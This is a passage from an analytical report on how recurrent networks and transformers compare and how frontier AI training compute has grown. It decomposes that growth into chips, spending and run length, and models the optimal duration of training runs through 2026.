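*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez et al., 2025) worked at a much larger scale and kept the gates' dependence on the hidden state. The method starts with a guess for all the hidden states, approximates the recurrence near that guess with a linear one, solves it with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three repetitions were enough for the paper's networks, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as processing tokens one at a time. With about seven billion parameters, the adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of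 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2.

To reduce the computation this requires, they changed the LSTM so that each number in the hidden state no longer mixes with the others during the recurrence. Mishra and colleagues object that this makes the network less expressive, and that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, gives a partial answer by showing that the number of sequential steps can grow as slowly as the square of the logarithm of the text length, provided the network is predictable, which roughly means that small disturbances die out.

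*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison of recurrent networks and transformers in this report. The xLSTM is a modern relative of the LSTM. In the version they tested, the gates do not depend on the hidden state, and the memory is stored as a matrix. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and seven billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a single run. At equal training compute, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer throughout this range. They explain that its recurrence needs less compute than attention on texts of 8,192 tokens, so a larger model can be trained with the same compute.

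This result also has limits. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. They compared it only with a standard transformer design from 2023, in which every parameter is active for every token, and they measured loss but not performance on practical tasks. The comparison also doesn't show the original LSTM's scaling exponent, which describes how the model improves with compute.

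The original LSTM had another weakness that faster training would not have fixed. Mishra and colleagues argue that LSTMs and similar networks predict text poorly mainly because their memory is too small. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into short lists of numbers, and doubling the length of these lists quadruples the size of its recurrent weight matrices. Newer recurrent networks store a whole matrix of numbers without needing so many extra weights. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, networks with the older kind of memory scored about 20 points lower than the newer ones on finding information in a text. A transformer avoids the problem by keeping a record of every earlier token, which takes more memory and computation as the text gets longer.

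LSTMs were therefore slow to train because of their particular form of recurrence, not because of recurrence in general. Their small memory would probably have limited them even with faster training. The successful newer designs also take a good deal from the transformer, including the small network after each attention layer, so their success doesn't show that a parallel LSTM would have done as well in 2017.

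Giving up sequential computation also makes models worse at some tasks. Danieli and colleagues tested single layers on parity, which means telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Their LSTM was always right, while the transformer and Mamba2 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues found that replacing one layer of a larger model with a fully sequential layer improved the model's accuracy and barely slowed training.

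Some developers now combine recurrence and attention in the same model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a hybrid outperformed a model with attention throughout, including on short texts. The developer's own site (Kimi, 2026) says its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, uses the same recurrent design. In K3, this design replaces ordinary attention in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Layers of this kind train faster than ordinary attention only on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

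## Where the growth in training compute came from

The transformer let a single training run use more chips, but developers still had to buy them. Developers had been using more and faster chips since well before 2017, so the transformer did not start the growth in training compute. It may have sped up that growth in language modelling, which at first used far less compute than the largest AI projects.

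### Three measurements of the trend

The best-known early measurement is a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Amodei and Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of 15 prominent systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Over those five years, the compute used to train the largest systems rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI later added older systems and found that training compute had doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

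Amodei and Hernandez attributed some of the growth to chips that did more operations per dollar, but more of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips, and large projects in the next two years used between 10 and 100. After 2016, bigger batches, faster connections and specialised chips such as Google's TPUs made even larger training runs possible.

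*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history of 123 milestone systems into three eras. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, when deep learning took off, training compute doubled about every six months. In late 2015, companies also began to train a separate group of much larger models, starting with AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as expected from earlier trends, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. Both changes came before the transformer was introduced in 2017.

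In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and summarised recent growth as four- to fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
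| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any release date | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the first estimate and the rest comes from the dates they cover. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, nearly the same period as OpenAI's, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Extending the period to February 2022 raised it to 5.7 months. The years after December 2017 give 4.5 months on their own, so growth was faster within each part than over the whole period. This is because the trend line for the later years starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. The earlier period ends with a few systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute, and most of the models that followed used less.

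Two of those systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect any trend that includes them. OpenAI's analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, which made growth look very fast. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov started from the same program and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute, as Sevilla and colleagues recount. His figures imply a doubling time of more than two years. Epoch AI leaves both Go programs out of its preferred trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Training compute for the ten largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 if the two programs are excluded, and 3.3-fold if they are included.

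The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their selection. They said they were not confident that these models were really distinct from the rest. Epoch AI now uses a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This rule gives a faster growth rate than the older definition.

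Both groups found that growth among the largest models had slowed in the late 2010s. Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments used only a small part of the hardware developers could already get, so they could grow quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, a run needed a large dedicated cluster, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed.

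Epoch AI tested the four- to fivefold rate by extending it from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The rate implies between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This is a lenient test, because Epoch AI chose the rate after seeing GPT-4. The data available in June 2020 gave 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for the frontier. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a wide range that contains the estimate for GPT-4.

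### The trend up to December 2026

More recent data have barely changed the long-run rate. Using Epoch AI's database, Our World in Data estimated in December 2026 that training compute for notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a little under twice Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the previous record holder, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

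GPT-6 Astra falls below the trend that fitted GPT-4 so well. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold growth a year would have led to about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and fivefold growth to about 7 × 10^27. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly half the first figure and an eighth of the second, which implies average growth of about 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3.

This could mean that the largest runs are growing more slowly, but one estimate is weak evidence. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, compute figures may be off in either direction by a factor of three if rated "confident", ten if "likely" and about 31 if "speculative". If the true figure for GPT-6 Astra were three times the estimate, the model would be back on the trend. The data could also be missing a larger run. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these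 are the newest leading models.

The same gap affects Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth for frontier language models since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold). According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is better established for 2020 to 2024 than for the two years since.

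The fivefold annual growth also describes the largest models, which are not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. At fivefold annual growth, the largest models would have used more than 50 times as much by the end of that period. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had found that extra post-training on a smaller model was a cheaper way to improve performance.

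### How language models caught up

Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models rose about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, compared with about fourfold for notable models of all kinds. Compute for the ten largest language models grew at least as quickly at first, but its growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The slowdown could have come at any time from April 2019 to December 2021, and the later rate could be anywhere from 3.1- to 7.3-fold a year.

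Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that language models were catching up with the largest AI systems. Their training compute started well below the frontier, grew quickly as language models became popular, and grew more slowly once it reached the frontier. If compute for language models grows tenfold a year while the frontier grows fourfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year, and a 16-fold gap closes in about three years. After that, the largest language models are the frontier, and their compute can grow only as fast as developers can enlarge the biggest training runs.

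This explanation fits the finding that only the largest language models clearly slowed down. A single constant growth rate adequately describes the data for notable language models as a whole, as one would expect if the smaller ones still had room to grow. Developers in other fields had also paid for very large runs before language models required them. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

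The transformer's contribution is harder to establish. It may have allowed language modelling to use as much compute as other fields already did, because developers had less to gain from training an LSTM on a large cluster. The growth in model size gives this some support. Sevilla and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the number of parameters in language models went from doubling every 18 to 24 months to doubling every four to eight months, with the change coming at some point between 2016 and 2018. But that interval begins more than a year before the transformer appeared, and training compute depends on more than the number of parameters.

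Training compute shows no such break. Epoch AI had little data from before June 2017, so it started its language model series then, and its 9.5-fold rate can't be compared with growth before the transformer. Sevilla and colleagues used data going back to 2009. Across 36 language systems, they found that compute doubled every 4.8 months, or grew about 5.7-fold a year, and they described the trend as fairly consistent over time.

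The reading would also be weaker if developers had already trained LSTMs at the scale of the largest projects in other fields. One possible example is the production version of Google's 2016 translation system. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 900 times its estimate for the original transformer. OpenAI's figures for two large vision projects of the time were lower, at about 5 petaflop/s-days for the image classifier Xception and 22 for a search that trained 12,800 small image networks.

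However, the figure of 79 depends on a guess. OpenAI multiplied the compute used for a smaller version by about 32, because Google had trained the production system on 100 to 1,000 times as much text but had gone through it only once rather than ten times. Without that multiplier, the estimate falls to 2.4 petaflop/s-days, about half the figure for Xception. Even this is 27 times as much as the original transformer used, so LSTMs could use more compute in 2016 than the first transformers did in 2017.

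Training compute also grew very quickly in a field that did not use transformers, so interest and money may be enough to explain such growth. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, the training compute of seven large-scale models of 2015 to 2017, from the first AlphaGo to AlphaZero, doubled about every three months, equivalent to 16-fold growth a year. Playing games against itself gives a program an unlimited supply of training data, though, so what worked for Go may not have worked for text.

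The catch-up is well supported, but the evidence does not show how much the transformer contributed to it. Developers could already train LSTMs with large amounts of compute, so the transformer more likely contributed by giving them a reason to keep using more. The strength of that reason depends on how much each design improves with extra compute.

### Dividing the growth into its parts

Whatever made developers want larger runs, they had three main ways to get them: buying more chips, using better chips and training for longer. Because the number of chips, their speed and the training time multiply together, their yearly growth rates multiply too. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so that each factor can have a share of the total:

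share of a factor = ln(yearly growth of the factor) / ln(yearly growth of training compute)

If training compute grew eightfold because the number of chips doubled and each chip became four times as fast, the number of chips would account for a third of the growth (ln 2 / ln 8) and their speed for two thirds.

Hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, can be used to separate growth in spending from improvements in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that it improves 1.35-fold a year. Training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year. If training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the usual range, spending on the chips in a run must have grown each year by the remaining factor, 4.5 / (1.35 × 1.4) = 2.38.

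| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35-fold | 0.30 | 20% |
| Spending on the chips in a run | 2.38-fold | 0.87 | 58% |
| Training time | 1.40-fold | 0.34 | 22% |
| Training compute | 4.50-fold | 1.50 | 100% |

More than half of the growth therefore comes from spending. The spending figure is what remains after accounting for the other two factors, so it includes any errors in them and any improvement in utilisation, but a rough check supports it. The cost of a run depends on the value of the chips and how long the run uses them, so it should grow by about 2.38 × 1.4 = 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. Price-performance has improved faster since 2023, by 49% a year. At that rate, better hardware would account for about 27% of the growth and spending for 51%.

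Epoch AI's own figure for the share of growth due to longer training is about one third rather than 22%, for two reasons. First, it measured a different group of models. The 1.4-fold rate is for language models since 2020 that were among the five largest at release. Epoch AI's decomposition used 63 models of all kinds since 2018 that were among the ten largest, and their training times grew 1.53-fold a year. Replacing 1.4 with 1.53 raises the share from 22% to 28%.

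Second, Epoch AI calculated each factor's share from a smaller total. Its three trends are 1.69-fold for the number of chips, 1.41-fold for the speed of each chip and 1.53-fold for training time. Multiplied together, they give 3.65-fold growth, less than the 4.17-fold growth it measured directly, because some models lack data on one factor and some on another. Training time accounts for ln 1.53 / ln 3.65, or 33%, of the growth that the three trends explain. The number of chips accounts for 41% and their speed for 27%.

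The 41% for the number of chips is lower than the 58% for spending because chips have also become more expensive. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and costs twice as much, its price-performance is the same. Epoch AI's method counts the faster chip as better hardware, whereas a decomposition by price-performance counts it as more spending. Part of the gain in speed comes from less precise number formats, because Epoch AI used each chip's peak speed for the format in which the model was trained.

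Utilisation accounts for a small part of the growth at most. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and they showed a rise of about 1.1-fold a year, which would explain around 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main analysis because the data were so poor.

Data on large clusters agree with these rates. If the number of chips grows 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip grows 1.41-fold, a cluster's total speed grows about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on data about more than 500 such machines, likewise concludes that the growth in training compute relied mainly on larger supercomputers.

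The transformer does not appear as a separate factor in any of these decompositions. Its parallel design should show up mostly as more chips per run, but that number was already growing quickly before 2017. In OpenAI's account, the typical range for large projects went from 1–8 chips in 2012–14 to 10–100 in 2014–16. That is roughly tenfold in two years, or threefold a year, compared with 1.69-fold a year since 2018. A tenfold increase is much easier when it means buying 50 chips rather than 50,000, so the slower growth since then does not show that the transformer made no difference.

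### Total compute and the compute of one run

The training compute of a single model doesn't measure how much computing hardware the world or one company has, because companies also use their chips to run experiments, train other models and answer users' requests. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez tracked single models because they thought this was a better guide than total hardware to how powerful the best systems were. At the time, most of the computing for neural networks already went to running finished models instead of training new ones.

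The world supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

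These figures are for new chips, which add to those already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock roughly tripled in 2025. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown slightly faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

The leading developers have expanded faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips of a given speed become cheaper. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, about a threefold increase each year. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew about fourfold a year, to the equivalent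 of 1.7 million H100 chips.

A company's total compute can grow while its largest training run shrinks. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A final training run at that time cost at most a few hundred million dollars, so most of the money must have gone to experiments and other models.

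The largest run of 2026 also seems to have used only part of its developer's hardware. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would equal about 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, with an H100's peak speed taken as 10^15 FLOP per second, it would need about 109 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The assumed speed is illustrative, but 109 days is a plausible length for such a run.

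The leading companies cannot outgrow world supply indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches roughly 80% within five years. From then on, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. A single training run could still grow faster than its developer's total computing power for a while if the developer gave it a larger share of the chips, leaving fewer for experiments and users.

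## How long a training run should last

A developer who cannot get more chips can still enlarge a training run by making it last longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3- to 1.5-fold. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time for 38 models. At the central rate, training times double roughly every two years, about twice as fast as for notable models of all kinds.

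Training runs probably cannot keep getting longer for many more years. A long run ties its developer to the methods, and often the chips, available when it began, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. If the run is long enough, the competitor ends up with the better model.

### The best length for a fixed deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, must finish a model by a set date, and can choose only when to start. The developer buys all the chips on the first day and keeps the same chips and methods until the end. If hardware and methods improve at a continuous rate g, those available L years before the deadline are worse than those on the deadline day by a factor of e^(−gL). The developer then uses them for L years, so the output of the run is

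output ∝ L × e^(−gL)

If only hardware improves, output means training compute per dollar. If methods improve as well, it means effective compute per dollar. Starting earlier raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when gL = 1, so the best length is

L = 1/g

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 1.35-fold growth a year corresponds to g = 0.30.

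The formula comes from weighing the gain from starting a run one month earlier against the loss. Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at g = 0.281, which makes chips from a month earlier about 2.3% worse value. The extra month adds 8.3% to the training time of a one-year run, which outweighs that loss, but only 1.7% to that of a five-year run, which doesn't. The gain and the loss are equal for a run of 3.55 years. If hardware improves faster, they are equal at a shorter length, because waiting a month brings a bigger improvement for the same loss of training time.

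Other things besides hardware improve while a developer waits. Methods get better, and so far budgets have grown too, so a developer who starts later can usually spend more. The continuous rates simply add up:

| What improves with waiting | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and methods | 0.822 | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
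| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and methods, with Epoch AI's newer rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The first four rows use estimates from 2022. The rate for methods came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Sevilla and colleagues called this rate the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that the true rate was higher.

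The last row is Epoch AI's update, which assumes hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and software threefold. Adding the logarithms gives 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. The 90% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because software progress could be anywhere from two- to sixfold a year. The best length would be about a year at twofold and a little under six months at sixfold.

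A developer loses little by missing the best length by a few months. With the newer rates, runs that end on the same date compare as follows:

| Length of run | Quality of chips and methods, relative to the deadline day | Output, relative to the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% | 67% |
| 6 months | 50% | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 37% | 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 94% |
| 18 months | 12% | 70% |

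A six-month run gives up only 6% of the possible effective compute. A developer with any other reason to hurry should therefore stop well short of 8.6 months, so 8.6 months is more useful as an upper limit than as a prediction.

### Adding chips during a run

The formula assumes that a developer has to wait to benefit from a larger budget. In practice, a developer can save the state of a run, add more chips and continue. Sevilla and colleagues also worked out the best length for a developer who receives new money throughout the run and immediately spends it on the latest chips. Starting early no longer means missing out on that money, so budget growth doesn't affect the best length. With no progress in methods, the best length is 3.55 years, the same as when only hardware improves.

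Epoch AI left budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate, arguing that developers can add newly acquired chips mid-run with some engineering effort. It kept hardware progress in, because a developer who buys chips at any point still gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

However, budgets cancel out completely only if methods do not improve. Chips added in the sixth month still run the training recipe chosen in the first. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026. With their original growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months when budgets do not grow. With Epoch AI's newer rates, including 2.38-fold annual growth in spending on chips, the same equation gives about seven months. On these assumptions, 8.6 months is somewhat too long.

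Several factors outside the model also favour shorter runs. Progress is uncertain, which gives developers a reason not to commit chips to one project for a year. Hardware breaks down, and bugs force developers to throw away work. According to Meta's log of one large project, the team could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines. A developer who rents a small share of a cloud provider's chips can wait until close to the deadline and then rent many at once.

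Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that developers may not have a fixed deadline, but replied that many laboratories start runs at different times. Among the models released in a given quarter, the one trained with the most compute will tend to be the one whose run was closest to the best length, even if nobody at its laboratory had calculated that length.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

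The historical record suggests that they do not. In 2023 a participant in a research mentorship programme at Epoch AI tested the model on data from 95 training runs, the only ones in an initial set of 746 that had the necessary information.

If developers timed their runs to get better hardware, they should have used recent chips. But the average run used a chip released 2.54 years earlier, which offered roughly half the computing speed per dollar of a new one. In runs above 10^20 FLOP, the chips were three years old on average. The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should have worse hardware because they started earlier. That pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were just four runs.

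Longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, but this doesn't show that developers could have gained by training for longer. The test calculated compute per dollar as speed per dollar multiplied by training time, and training times varied by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

Two of the model's main assumptions also failed the test. One was that hardware improves smoothly. New chips arrive every year or two, so postponing a two-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. The other was that a chip's value depends only on the run it was bought for. Developers can use chips for other work afterwards or rent them out, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the model implies. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, the model would imply waiting until the last moment and renting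 them all at once, which limits on parallel training make impossible.

People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they did not plan around future hardware or software because both were too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. This claim is secondhand, but if true, it would be a real example of the mid-run upgrades discussed above.

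Even so, the model's upper limits looked plausible in the test. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit then under discussion, 5.4 months. Extending the trend in each year's longest run to 2030 gave 6.6 months, and the test's conclusion was a rough limit of about six months for runs before then. The agreement with the model is weaker than it looked at the time, because Epoch AI's data now includes the 296-day run of OpenAI Five, which is longer than several of the limits in the table. However, OpenAI Five is a game-playing system and so a poor guide to language models.

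A researcher who co-wrote the original analysis later replied with newer data. Training times for notable models had grown around 30% a year over the previous decade, and recent large runs often took up to 90 days. If that trend continued, runs would last nine months by the end of the 2020s. The researcher accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

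This reply is reasonable, because an upper limit can hold whether or not developers use the formula. Fear of a late release pushes developers towards shorter runs, so the limit still holds. The objections about hardware could weaken the limit, since a developer who trains on three-year-old chips anyway gains less by waiting. But these objections matter less now than in 2022, because the 8.6-month estimate depends mostly on software progress, which accounts for 1.10 of the total rate of 1.40. With no hardware progress, the best length would rise only to 10.9 months.

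The more important assumption is that developers cannot change their methods during a run. In practice, they cannot easily change a model's basic design halfway through, but they can change the mix of training text and apply new post-training methods afterward. If a developer could adopt half of all software progress without restarting, the best length would be about 14 months.

### When the trend meets the limit

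Epoch AI projects that training times will reach the limit of 8.6 months in May 2027 if they keep growing 1.4-fold a year. The 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so training times may already have reached the limit.

After that, without the contribution of longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. To keep the 4.5-fold rate, developers would have to increase spending on the chips in a run by 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Epoch AI suggests that they could build clusters faster or spread one run over several sites.

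OpenAI may already be using more chips instead of training for longer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next, which could allow a run about four times as large in the same training time.

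OpenAI has not said how long GPT-6 Astra's training run took, and Brockman would not discuss the model's internal details. Extrapolating the 1.4-fold trend back from May 2027 gives about seven months for a frontier model released in September 2026. The earlier calculation for Astra, which assumed a chip speed and 40% utilisation, gave 109 days, or about three and a half months. That would be well below the trend. But the run could have lasted seven months if utilisation was only about 21%, or if the model used twice the estimated compute, which is well within the estimate's margin of error.

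OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, about four months before release. That date doesn't show when the main training run began either, because developers can start on older text and add newer text later. The run may have started long before April.

xAI's Grok 5 looks like a candidate for a very long run, but the evidence is ambiguous. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Elon Musk said in April 2026 that the company's Colossus 2 cluster was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026 and still had not done so in early December. Over the same period the company spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, so the delay says little about the length of any one run.

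Smaller developers publish more about their training runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft used about 8,000 chips of the same generation as OpenAI's. At the speed and utilisation assumed for GPT-6 Astra, the main phase would have taken about nine days, or 18 at half that utilisation. Pre-training another small model, *EngGPT2* (2026), took about 23 days on up to 512 older chips.

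Both models used far too little training compute to count as frontier models, so neither is evidence for or against the trend. Microsoft's model used less than 1% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. But the two models do show that runs of a few weeks or less are still possible in 2026 for developers who don't need the largest amounts of compute.

### Why new models appear every few weeks

The frequent appearance of new leading models does not necessarily mean that training has become faster. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each.

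Some of these changes at the top were very small, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, led for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it by 1.3 points, although the confidence interval for each score spans more than nine points. Counting only statistically significant gains would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the overall pattern: GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared, and competition has since become much stronger.

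New leaders can appear seven weeks apart even if each model took much longer to train. If four laboratories each spend eight months training a model and start two months apart, a new model appears every two months. One laboratory can achieve the same pace by running several projects at once, as xAI was doing with its seven models.

Post-training shortens the gaps further, because a developer can refine and release the base model from one main training run more than once. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models from one base model, for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, and combined them. xAI built Grok 4.5 on an existing base with 1.5 trillion parameters, adding coding data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports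 that Musk planned frequent further releases.

OpenAI's version numbers show how different the two rhythms can be. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.5 by the following April, with four numbered versions in between. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* notes that GPT-6 Astra came about a year after GPT-5 but only about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6. Developers seldom say which versions share a base model, so the numbers alone cannot show how often OpenAI trained a new one. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and that the same data disclosures will cover later releases in its lifecycle.

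A company can skip base training by starting from a model that someone else has published. Thomson Reuters built its two Thomson models on Alibaba's openly available Qwen models, using no more than 368 chips at any stage. The work took three months from the first experiments, including data preparation. These figures do not include the time and compute Alibaba had already spent training the base models.

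Post-training takes time too, though, and can account for a much larger share of the days than of the compute. For EngGPT2, the stages after pre-training used about 7% of the chip-hours but, if they ran one after another, more than 40% of the days. In mid-September 2026, Musk said xAI's Grok 4.8 would finish its main training that week and then begin reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Almost twelve weeks later, several versions of the model were still in beta testing.

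## How LSTMs and transformers improve with more compute

Adding chips or lengthening a training run increases training compute, which lowers the model's loss. If the transformer turns extra compute into a lower loss more efficiently than the LSTM, that would help explain why developers of language models kept enlarging their training runs after 2017. Researchers measure this efficiency by fitting a scaling law to each design.

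### The law and its symbols

A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the formula L = E + A × C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. It depends on the text, so two designs trained on the same text should have the same E. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks, with ten times as much compute multiplying it by 10^(−α). The coefficient A sets the height of the curve. Formally, A is the reducible loss at 1 FLOP, but that value has no practical meaning. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α.

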